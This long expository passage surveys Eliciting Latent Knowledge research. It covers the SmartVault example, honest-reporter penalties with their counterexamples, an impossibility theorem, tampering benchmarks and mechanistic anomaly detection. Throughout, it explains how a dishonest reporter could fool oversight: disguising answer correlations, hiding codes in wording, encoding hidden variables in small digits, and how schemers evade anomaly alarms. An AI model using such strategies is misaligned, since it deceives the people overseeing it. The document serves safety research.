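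Suppose the odds that a dictionary is correct start at one in a million, and that a correct dictionary passes each such check 99% of the time and an unrelated one 50% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.98, so after 21 passes they slightly favour the dictionary. But if part of the reporter searches for answers that will pass, the reporter would pass whether or not the dictionary was correct, so passing is not evidence that the dictionary is correct. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but they had no precise account of what counts as a reason for passing.

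Philosophers of language suggest using a word's history as another kind of evidence. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in the 1840s and other speakers learned the name from them. People could similarly follow the AI's variables through training and record what each one responded to when it first appeared. If a variable formed in response to real diamonds, that would be evidence against a dictionary that translated it as "fake". The method would work less well if the AI reorganised its whole model between two inspections.

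Sometimes the human concept doesn't settle which mapping is right. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An AI built to make diamonds that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to people deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that determines how much we should care about it. Studying the AI's model more closely won't answer such questions, because the answers depend on what people value. Narrow elicitation can mostly avoid them, since the owner can learn that her diamond is in the robber's bag without anyone deciding whether carbon-14 counts.

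### What a perfect translation leaves out

Suppose people overcome these difficulties and find the correct mapping for every concept they have. Because the mapping identifies what "diamond" refers to, a reporter that uses it will report when the diamond is gone, even if the plan worked through z. But the mapping covers only human concepts, so it can't describe z, and it gives states 1 and 2 of the eight-state model the same description.

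The same thing happens in the Game of Life. Two of its motionless patterns, the loaf and the eater, have seven live cells each. People would call either one "a Stable of size 7", and that would be the correct translation. But an eater in the right position can absorb a glider and return to its original shape within a few steps, whereas the same glider might destroy a loaf. The AI knows which pattern is there. People can ask whether a Stable of size 7 will still be there at step 60 and get an honest answer. They could also ask for "a Stable that survives a D" if they thought of it, but a translator that covers only their existing words gives them no reason to.

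The word "jade" is a less artificial example. In 1763 it covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody distinguished until a century later. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jadeite, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. If the owner asks whether her jade would still be there, the correct answer in the language of 1763 is yes. The translation is accurate, but it omits the fact that matters most if people's wellbeing turns out to depend on jadeite and not on nephrite.

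If a translation is linear, we can calculate the minimum it must leave out. Suppose an AI has 1,000 features that can vary independently and people have 50. Any table of weights from the first to the second leaves at least 950 independent ways for the AI's features to change without changing any human feature. Better weights can't reduce this minimum, because it depends only on the number of features on each side. People may not care about most of these changes, but the mapping doesn't show which ones they would care about if they understood them.

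The translated answers also don't show whether anything is missing. An AI that could distinguish only the four rows of the eight-state model would give the same answers as one that could distinguish all eight states.

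## Whether training can find the honest translation

A correct mapping from the AI's variables to human concepts helps people only if training produces a reporter that uses it. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on every case people can label, so the labels can't determine which one training finds. But the two reach those answers in different ways, so designers could try to penalise something that only the simulator has to do.

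Christiano and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the first term is zero for each, and training should select the one with the smaller penalty. The researchers examine five penalties and describe a situation in which each one favours a bad reporter.

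### Short reporters and fast reporters

The human simulator needs a whole human world model, plus a procedure for drawing conclusions from footage. The direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour it. Designers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only one definition, while the simulator would still need most of the human model. If this narrow reporter proved trustworthy, designers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

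However, the human model stays the same size as AI improves, while the definitions can keep growing. Suppose the human model takes a million bits to write down. Defining "a person in the room" takes 10,000 bits if the predictor thinks in solid bodies, and the definition gets ten times longer with each step down, first to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. At the level of atoms it is as long as the human model, and at the level of fields it is ten times as long. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that there can't be new layers of physics forever. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, as large patterns did in the Game of Life.

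The simulator may also be able to reuse part of the predictor instead of learning its human model from scratch. A predictor that forecasts footage of people must already represent a lot about how people think, and the reporter could draw on that. Blocking the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, though, because the reporter could still learn its own human model.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to run inference across the human model, whereas the translator can look the answer up in work the predictor has already done. The translator's speed advantage might grow as the predictor becomes more powerful. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking anything up may involve so many of them that translation becomes slow too.

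Which reporter is faster then depends on how hard the training questions are for the simulator. Designers would need many puzzles that are hard to solve from the footage but that the predictor has already solved. A question about an encrypted message doesn't help if the predictor can't read the message either. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that somebody could build such a dataset, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

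### Reading the predictor before it finishes

The predictor computes the forecast footage last. The simulator needs that footage, but the translator can use variables from earlier in the computation. This suggests penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The predictor computes the theft at step 30 and the rip at step 80. The translator can therefore report that the diamond is gone as soon as step 30 is done, while the simulator needs the result of step 80 to determine whether people will notice.

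The penalty can also favour dishonesty. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor computes the tampering at step 10 and the theft at step 30. A reporter that stops once it has established that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is safe answers "Yes" at step 10, while an honest reporter has to continue to step 30. If this shortcut ever saves time during training without causing errors, training may find it.

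### A reporter that fits only one predictor

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, a check that would mean nothing in a different network. The human simulator reads only the plan and the footage, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents them the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

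This penalty is principled because knowing the human model and how it maps onto the AI's model already means knowing a good deal about the AI's model. The translator's parameters could therefore both define the reporter and describe part of the predictor, so a predictor and its translator might together take less space than a predictor and a simulator.

A bad reporter can meet this requirement by memorising what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen part of the predictor. It outputs nonsense if that part doesn't match and behaves like the human simulator if it does. The reporter therefore works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score.

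Memorising a predictor takes a lot of space unless the predictor has a short description. A vast simulation of atoms might have one, because every atom follows the same few laws. But the predictor also needs the world's starting state, including what the people in it are like, which can't be described briefly. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

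### Answers that do not fit together

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. The simulator's answers are geared to convincing people about each video separately, so they might look odd when people compare them.

In the researchers' example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans also have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, which looks harmless but can corrupt nearby locations and so help to hack the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People notice X but don't know it matters, so they still put the probability of tampering at 1%.

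When X is present, the predictor forecasts reassuring footage about half the time, with 49% coming from tampering and 1% from a real defence. Given reassuring footage, the human simulator reasons as a person would. Either the vault tampered or it stopped the robber, and because the two seemed equally unlikely beforehand, each now gets a probability of 50%. Over all plans with X, its reported chance of tampering is therefore

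0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The simulator's reported chance that the diamond is safe is also 25%. If tampering and a safe diamond were independent, both would occur in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). But the simulator almost never reports both, because once one of them explains the footage, a person has no reason to suspect the other. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as independence implies.

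The strong negative correlation reveals the simulator because it suggests that the reporter inferred a story from the footage to explain it. People can look for this pattern without knowing why X matters, because they can see that X makes reassuring footage far more common than they expected.

A bad reporter can disguise the pattern by sometimes reporting both events. It has to keep the share of reassuring footage at 50%. If it reports each event with probability t and makes the two look independent, it reports neither with probability (1 − t)². Setting this equal to 0.5 gives a t of about 0.293.

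| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator | Disguised simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% | 29.3% |
| Reports the diamond safe | 1% | 25% | 29.3% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | 0.25% | 8.6% |
| Both, if independent | 0.5% | 6.25% | 8.6% |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's "both" at 0.5%, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The disguised simulator passes the check, yet it reports that the diamond is safe about 29 times as often as it should. Some of its answers are implausible, because it reports both a successful defence and tampering in about a sixth of the reassuring cases. Training favours the disguise if it penalises those answers less than it would have penalised the correlation.

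The reporter would have to find such patterns for many features, not only X, and determine in which direction people are wrong about each. Running the full predictor repeatedly to do this would be slow. But if the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a rough model of size 2N might catch enough human errors to guide the disguise with almost no extra computation.

This penalty might still work if designers choose the inputs at random. A dishonest reporter that can't predict which other cases people will compare would need false answers that are consistent across all of them, and answering truthfully may take the least computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, but they describe their argument that it would take little computation as "very far from watertight".

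### Combining the penalties

The penalties may be more useful together. They might make simulation so difficult that the best bad reporter contains a direct translator and uses it alongside a few dishonest shortcuts. Designers could then try to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible but less than 50% likely.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests a fallback for deploying a powerful AI without more research. Developers would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Suppose each of ten reporters had a 30% chance of being honest. If those chances were independent, at least one would be honest with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. They wouldn't be independent, though, because all ten would learn from similar labels. The method would also fail if training rewarded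 reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

Mistaken labels are also a problem because a few of them can outweigh a small penalty. Keeping a billion labels free of mistakes requires an error rate below about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid checking every label that carefully. If a handful of examples determines which of the two reporters training produces, designers may be able to find those examples and relabel or remove them.

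### What the contest added

The Alignment Research Center spent $274,000 on its 2022 contest, with prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Its researchers had already considered the ideas in most entries, and were surprised by how often different people proposed the same thing.

One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, which designers could do by rewarding answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. If two vaults produce identical footage but only one still has its diamond, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers.

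A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a simulated dice roll. Suppose a person who saw the footage would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10%. The reporter takes some digits from the predictor's state and reports a theft whenever they fall in the lowest tenth of their range. Its answers differ between vaults with identical footage, but the difference has nothing to do with where the diamonds are.

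Other entrants wanted to reward answers that help a second AI, for example to work out the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help less. But the reporter could hide a code in its wording, so that "Yes, it's there" and "It's there, yes" give the second AI different information. Designers could require one-word answers and check them for consistency, but the reporter could then put its code into answers about things the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It might also use its answer about whether the vault has tampered with the camera, since the footage doesn't settle that either.

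Several proposals tried to detect the simulator by looking for a model of a human inside it. If a reporter was easy to adapt to predict human behaviour, it probably contained such a model. The Alignment Research Center replies that training might find a scrambled version of the simulator, which still answers the questions, but adapting it would be no easier than building a predictor of human behaviour from scratch.

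Another approach relies on continuity. In the series of robberies with faster and faster screens, the simulator's answer changes abruptly at the tenth attempt, although the world has hardly changed since the ninth. Designers could penalise such jumps if they knew when two states of the world were close. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence changes very little in the network even though the new sentence describes a very different world. The honest answers would then jump more than the dishonest ones.

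Designers could also compress the predictor's state before the reporter receives it, so that the state can still be used to answer many questions but not to work out what the footage will show. However, the most efficient compression might run the human simulator first and keep only its conclusions. It is unclear whether any system could do this with little computation. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the proposal makes a bad reporter's task harder.

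Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal to use the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. Designers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer about the diamond from "Yes" to "No". They then rerun the later part of the computation and see how the other answers change. If the reporter is a translator, removing the diamond should also change the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If it is a simulator, the smallest change may be to the forecast footage, which comes last and so affects nothing else in the predictor.

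### Making the predictor use human concepts

All these methods work with whatever world model the predictor has learned. Designers could instead train the predictor to forecast with human concepts from the start, by penalising variables that have no simple human counterpart. If this worked, translation would be easy, and the AI couldn't choose plans that rely on z because it wouldn't represent z.

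The drawback is worse forecasts. Suppose z is true half the time, and the camera fails with probability 0.9 when z is true and 0.1 when it is false. A predictor that represents z can correctly forecast 90% of the time whether the camera will fail. For a predictor that lacks z, the failures are random and happen half the time, so it can do no better than a coin toss. Christiano and colleagues would not count this as a solution, because they require the honest model to predict about as well as the original. The approach might still be worthwhile for a vault whose owner can tolerate a few more robberies.

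The predictor might also encode z in a way designers don't notice. For example, it could put the chance that the diamond is present at 90.0% when z is false and 90.1% when z is true, then use the last digit in later calculations. Every variable would still have a human name. To prevent this, designers would have to check that each variable carries only the information its name describes, which is close to the problem they were trying to avoid.

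### Whether success would prove too much

Some researchers doubt that any method could guarantee a correct translation from a limited set of easy cases. They consider what would follow from a method that always produces a reporter whose "Yes" answers are all correct and include at least one case people couldn't label. People could add that case to the training data, train a new predictor and reporter, and repeat until they had covered every case, provided they could always find a suitable predictor.

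A few labels seem unlikely to teach a reporter how to extend a concept to strange cases, because that depends on what people care about. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. A reporter would have to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to know that the change matters for "Is the dog healthy?" but not for "Is the diamond in the vault?", and the labels don't contain that information.

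Critics reply that repeating the process adds no evidence, so if the last reporter is right about everything, the original labels and the predictor must already have contained the answers. They also argue that each round could extend the reporter to new cases without ever reaching harder ones. For example, a program that can classify short essays could next handle the same essays with one blank space at the end, then two, and so on for ever, without learning to classify a longer essay.

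The guarantee is also unrealistically strong. If each round has a small chance of error, the errors add up over many rounds, as they did in the chain of delegates. Combining reporters that use different sensors could help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

For the SmartVault, the most useful reply is that the reporter can be allowed to say "unclear". The AI can then look for plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe, without anyone having to decide about mirror-image dogs. Supporters of the argument answer that knowing when to say "unclear" also requires knowing what people value. That may be true in borderline cases, but a reporter might still recognise an ordinary theft carried out by an unfamiliar method. The supporters also acknowledge that they haven't proved anything impossible. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a promise of perfect safety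 in all cases, but a weaker reason to give up on narrow elicitation.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a result about a different question, whether feedback on an AI's answers can ensure that it becomes honest. They use causal influence diagrams to state the question precisely.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter, which receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer. The diagram has a circle for each fact about the world, a square for the AI's decision and a diamond for its reward. Each measurement has an arrow to the square, which means that the AI can see it before deciding. Sunshine has arrows to the measurements because it affects them. It has no arrow to the decision, because no instrument records it, and none to the reward, because the developers can't see it either.

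The developers can represent new circumstances by changing part of the diagram. They might suppose that the weather station has moved to a hotter country, which raises the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C, or that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". In this framework, an agent is a complete specification of how the AI would behave under each such change. It is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward under all of them.

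An honest answer can still be false. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest but wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and true answers are the same once an agent is capable enough and sees enough to work out the truth. It therefore seems reasonable to reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones.

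Their impossibility theorem shows how this can fail. It has four conditions:

- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions.
- The evaluator does make mistakes under at least one other condition.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

The theorem states that such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

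To see why, suppose the developers judge that the sun was shining whenever a day was warm and dry. This judgment is always right in the places where they train the AI. One scoring rule gives a point for the answer about sunshine that is most probably true, and another gives a point for matching the developers' judgment. In training, the two rules award the same points, so the same behaviour is best under both.

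Next, the developers deploy the AI in a city with dust storms, where some warm, dry days are dark. The AI can recognise these days from the wind, but the developers would still call them sunny. On these days, the two rules reward opposite answers. An agent that does as well as possible under the second rule everywhere was also perfect under the first rule during training, so a strategy that does not favour one perfect agent over another may produce it. In the new city, this agent says that the sun is shining when it has good evidence of a dust storm.

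If the developers had mislabelled every dust storm during training, only the wrong answer would earn the reward. The researchers' other theorem covers this case. Random mistakes do less damage, because if the developers mislabelled one day in ten at random, the truth would still be the best guess about their label.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves less than its name suggests. A strategy counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it may produce either agent, so the conclusion is close to the assumption. The theorem is useful because it shows that a successful method must give developers some reason other than the feedback to expect the honest agent.

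Human-compatible concepts aren't enough for training to find the honest translation, because the theorem already assumes that the AI and the developers share every variable. So even a predictor that forecasts using human concepts could end up with an evaluation simulator as its reporter. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about z, because z isn't in a shared vocabulary. The assumption of shared variables may be hard to relax. The researchers ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

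They also assume that the evaluator understands how the world works and can make mistakes only for lack of information, an assumption that favors the developers. They consider only questions about the values of variables, not, for example, questions about what causes what. They say their results apply both to AI systems that only answer questions and to those that act.

Developers can escape the theorem by making one of its conditions false. They could widen the training conditions until the evaluator makes no mistakes anywhere else, but this is hardest where people most need the AI's help. They could also use a method that isn't indifferent, which the five penalties and feedback based on what researchers find inside the network both attempt. Ordinary gradient descent may already tend towards one reporter, which would help if developers knew which one. Since the theorem rules out only certainty,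 they might also settle for a method that usually works.

Friedl and colleagues explain that economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information don't carry over to ELK. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them. But the auctioneer knows that bidders want the item and gives it to the winner, whereas ELK training shapes what the AI aims for, and the AI has to stay honest later, when nobody rewards its answers.

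### Tests on trained models

Experiments can show how often real networks behave like one reporter or the other, which neither the counterexamples nor the theorem can do. In an early set of experiments, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether the correct answer was still present inside a model when it gave a false one.

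The researchers used linear probes, which classify statements as true or false from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The models' activity distinguished true from false statements better in truthful contexts than in untruthful ones, and the best probe closed 89% of that gap. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. The 75% figure matters more for ELK because overseers can label only the easier cases. It suggests that the honest reading often generalises, but a quarter of the gap remained even though the researchers had ordinary words for everything the models knew.

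*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, uses a setup closer to the vault example. Its four datasets contain cases where every measurement indicates success, and the task is to tell real successes from tampering. The methods the researchers tried did better than simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

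Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built something much more like a reporter in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. It could recover facts that researchers had trained into the other model and that didn't appear in the text that model was reading. It could do this even though it had never trained on activations from a model altered in that way. On three of four tasks, the best version matched or beat every earlier method they compared it with.

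This is encouraging evidence that a reporter can learn to translate in new situations. But researchers had planted the hidden facts, so they could check the oracle's answers. They couldn't have done that for a fact like z. An oracle that learns from human descriptions could also learn to say what a person would expect to find in the activations, and on most ordinary facts those answers would sound just as good.

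In the 2026 experiments on Claude described earlier, changing an unspoken step of reasoning also changed the model's answer. This is better evidence that the model was using the step than the correlation a probe finds, although the same tool missed the line lengths the model was tracking.

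## Warnings without translation, and teaching humans new concepts

A correct translation of every human concept still leaves out z, so overseers need something else to protect against facts like z. They could use an alarm that goes off when an unfamiliar process produces a familiar result, even if nobody can say what the process is, or they could learn the missing concept.

### The usual reason for a picture

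ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes such an alarm. Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model has arrived at a familiar output for the usual internal reason. For the vault, the procedure would be:

1. The designers collect many situations where the camera shows a diamond and they are sure nobody has tampered with it.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and its inputs, of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these situations.
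3. When the search proposes a new plan whose forecast also shows a diamond, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, they reject the plan or investigate.

The forecast needs explaining because it is so specific. A picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, cameras at different angles show the same stone, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Ordinarily this is because a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light into the cameras. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the stone still looks the same only because the robber copied its appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here somebody caused an enormous disturbance and arranged for it to leave no trace.

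Christiano and colleagues had earlier proposed examining why a dictionary passes consistency checks, as well as whether it passes. Anomaly detection similarly looks for the explanation of the forecast itself, and needs no dictionary. ARC hopes to write this explanation in a mathematical language that a program can check, so that nobody has to understand it. That makes the method promising for z. If a plan fools the camera through z, light from the diamond no longer explains the picture, and the alarm can go off even though nobody knows what z is.

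ARC suggests a small test case in the Game of Life. Two sensors each report whether a single cell is live, and the second sensor is 50 cells further along the diagonal. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a glider that triggers the first sensor triggers the second 200 steps later. In every training case, a single glider triggers both sensors this way. But somebody could also send two gliders, timed to give the same readings. A predictor that models the grid still has to compute one glider in the first case and two in the second.

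This method looks for inputs that the model handles differently from its training data, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unlike that data. It may therefore flag an ordinary-looking plan that works in an unusual way and pass over a strange-looking one that works in the usual way. The method might also catch a scheming model, whose answers depend on the facts during training but on its strategy once it starts to lie. People could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless a single lie had already done irreparable damage.

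Nobody can yet carry out the second step. A proof is far too much to expect for a large network, and ARC doesn't have an adequate definition of a weaker kind of explanation. ARC starts by presuming that parts of a computation are unrelated, then revises its estimate when somebody points out a connection.

### A harmless novelty and a harmful one

In 2025 David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a series of posts on the obstacles to this work. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. The training cases contained no nanobots. The diamond is safe, but it is hard to say whether the camera shows it for the usual reason.

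The difficulty is worse with z. Suppose plan C uses z to hold the diamond where no thief can move it, and plan D uses z to make the camera show the diamond after it is gone. If z never occurred in the training cases, a detector that measures only how unusual a plan is may give both plans the same score.

A more detailed explanation helps a little. The diamond stays put because nothing disturbs it much, and the camera shows it because light from the pedestal reaches the lens. Plan D interferes with the light and plan C doesn't, so the designers could set the alarm to monitor only the light. But then it wouldn't detect a robber who leaves a fake, since light from a fake reaches the lens normally. If the alarm also monitors what keeps the diamond in place, plan C sets it off too.

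False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If 100 of 10,000 plans are harmless novelties and one is tampering, an alarm that flags every novelty goes off 101 times. The owner can reject all 101 if she has plenty of other plans. But every plan that works against a robber with nanobots may be new. ARC's researchers accept some false alarms but expect them mostly in outlandish situations. Matolcsi suspects that a slightly unusual drill would be enough to cause one.

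ARC proposes to tell such cases apart by looking for the odd results that half-finished tampering would produce. Suppose an AI steals the diamond and fakes the pictures from ten cameras. The designers ask what the predictor would forecast if each act of faking had only a 50% chance of happening. The cameras would all agree with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Otherwise, some would show a diamond and others an empty pedestal. Removing half the actions from an honest defence might let the thief in, but the cameras would still agree. This test could therefore tell plan D from plan C without anyone understanding z.

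However, the test doesn't work if the tampering is all or nothing, as when the AI hires someone to fake every camera. In such cases, ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but nobody has worked out how. The test can also flag an honest AI. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and their pictures no longer match the others. ARC had no solution to this when Matolcsi wrote.

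If designers had a slow model they trusted, they could define an anomaly as any case where a fast model's answer differed from the slow model's. But they would still have to detect the difference without running the slow model, and Matolcsi doubts they could. A strong chess program often picks the same move as a procedure that works through every possible continuation, but there is little reason to expect parts of the program's network to correspond to parts of the procedure.

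Matolcsi worries most about regularities that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so anyone searching for explanations has to accept some things as brute facts. If they also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, a schemer will go unnoticed. One reply is that ordinary training already separates facts to memorise from facts that follow from general rules, and the search could do the same. Matolcsi answers that training can produce a good predictor without exposing scheming, so imitating it might not expose scheming either. An ARC researcher concedes that any realistic use of the method has to deal with this problem, but expects it to become more concrete once there is a precise notion of explanation.

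### Whether two reasons can always be told apart

Anomaly detection also assumes that when two different reasons can produce the same output, a reasonably fast procedure can tell which one did. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for possible counterexamples in number theory. To check whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. With a = 2, for example, 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 2, and 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8. Almost every number that passes is prime, but a few others, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

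Suppose people had no better test for primes than the Fermat test, and had invented the word "prime" to explain why some numbers pass it. If they searched for a "prime" with an extra property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they might well get a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for good footage could find sensor tampering. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test would forecast the footage correctly, but nothing inside it would distinguish a real diamond from a false picture, so no alarm could detect the difference and no training could produce an honest reporter.

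Some tests for primes are better than the Fermat test. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves remainder 1, so 561 isn't prime. But people knew the Fermat test long before they had the better ones, and an AI might also learn a weak test first. In every example ARC has of two clearly different reasons, some known fast procedure can separate them. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

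If the principle is false, the overseers could fall back on sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier. They could treat anything odd in the records as possible tampering, but ARC's earlier objections to relying on sensors would still apply.

By mid-2026 anomaly detection was no longer a priority at ARC. In an overview of the group's work, one of its researchers calls it an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. The group now concentrates on estimating from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, without needing to observe an example first.

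### Experiments with false measurements

Roger and colleagues built their four measurement-tampering datasets to test simpler detectors, which don't need a theory of explanation. Each dataset has a trusted part, where every measurement matches what happened, and a larger untrusted part, where some measurements falsely show success. A model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector never sees the true answers in training.

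In one dataset, the vault is a short Python program that holds a diamond object. Three measurements check the greatest shine found in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code makes the remaining two checks pass anyway.

A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A model that trains on the true answers provides the ceiling. Roger and colleagues compared four new methods with simple fine-tuning:

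- One method starts from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that an attempt at tampering partly failed. It trains a probe to recognise these cases, then looks for the same signs where all the measurements indicate success.
- Another trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look the least like the trusted ones.
- A third removes from the model's activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe for success on the trusted cases.
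- The last leaves some untrusted cases out of part of the fine-tuning, so that the model is less likely to learn to treat signs of tampering as signs of success.

| Dataset | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code removes the diamond and deceives all three checks | All four methods beat simple fine-tuning |
| Generated stories | An AI misses its profit target and fakes the bank's website | Three methods helped but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
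| Text properties | A rewritten text has the expected features for the wrong reason | Two methods helped but stayed below the ceiling |
| Program correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | Simple fine-tuning did better than the new methods |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the methods came to the ceiling on the diamond dataset. The methods did worst on the programs. The model was also worst at predicting the measurements there (0.77 on the same scale, against 0.97 for the diamonds), which limits how much a detector can find in it.

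Looking for the least familiar successes has the difficulty described above, because this method would rate plans C and D alike if they were equally unusual. Looking for signs of failed tampering could work better, but only if some attempts had failed, and Roger and colleagues point out that two of their datasets contain no strong evidence of this kind. They also wrote many of the tricks themselves and calculated the scores using labels for what really happened, which nobody would have for tampering through z.

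Later results are also mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors on models with systematic quirks, like the ones that made mistakes whenever they saw the name "Bob". Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake.

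### Using alarms and reporters together

Training many reporters and rejecting any plan that one of them flags would also give the owner warnings she can act on without understanding them. It has a similar drawback. If each of ten reporters wrongly flags 3% of safe plans, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given safe plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the reporters tend to make the same mistakes, she gets fewer false alarms but less protection.

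The more plans a search considers, the less protection any set of alarms gives. If the alarms together catch 99% of tampering plans, a search that considers 1,000 such plans will find about ten that set off no alarm. So if the alarms keep going off, the owner should stop the search and find out why, rather than let it continue until a plan gets through.

An anomaly alarm would work best alongside an honest reporter. Plans C and D both set off the alarm, but a direct translator reports that the diamond is on its pedestal under plan C and not under plan D. The owner then knows that plan C keeps the diamond safe for a reason she doesn't understand. A human simulator would report that the diamond was there under both plans, leaving her with only the alarm.

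Some researchers would build the warning into the reporter. Before answering, it would check whether its answer depends on how people might refine their concepts as they learn more. If so, it would add that it was leaving out something they can't yet understand. In the earlier example of a plan that turns jadeite into nephrite, the answer about the jade is "No" if people later restrict the word to jadeite and "Yes" if they keep it for both minerals, so the reporter answers "Yes" with a warning. The reporter gives no warning about a harmless novelty that affects no such answer.

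This separates harmful novelties from harmless ones better than measuring how unusual they are, but the reporter has to predict how people would refine their concepts, which depends on what they would come to value. The warnings might also become too common. If nearly every answer from a very capable AI carried one, the owner could either ignore them and give up oversight, or allow only the plans that people understood and get little more than human experts could offer.

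### New words for a model's concepts

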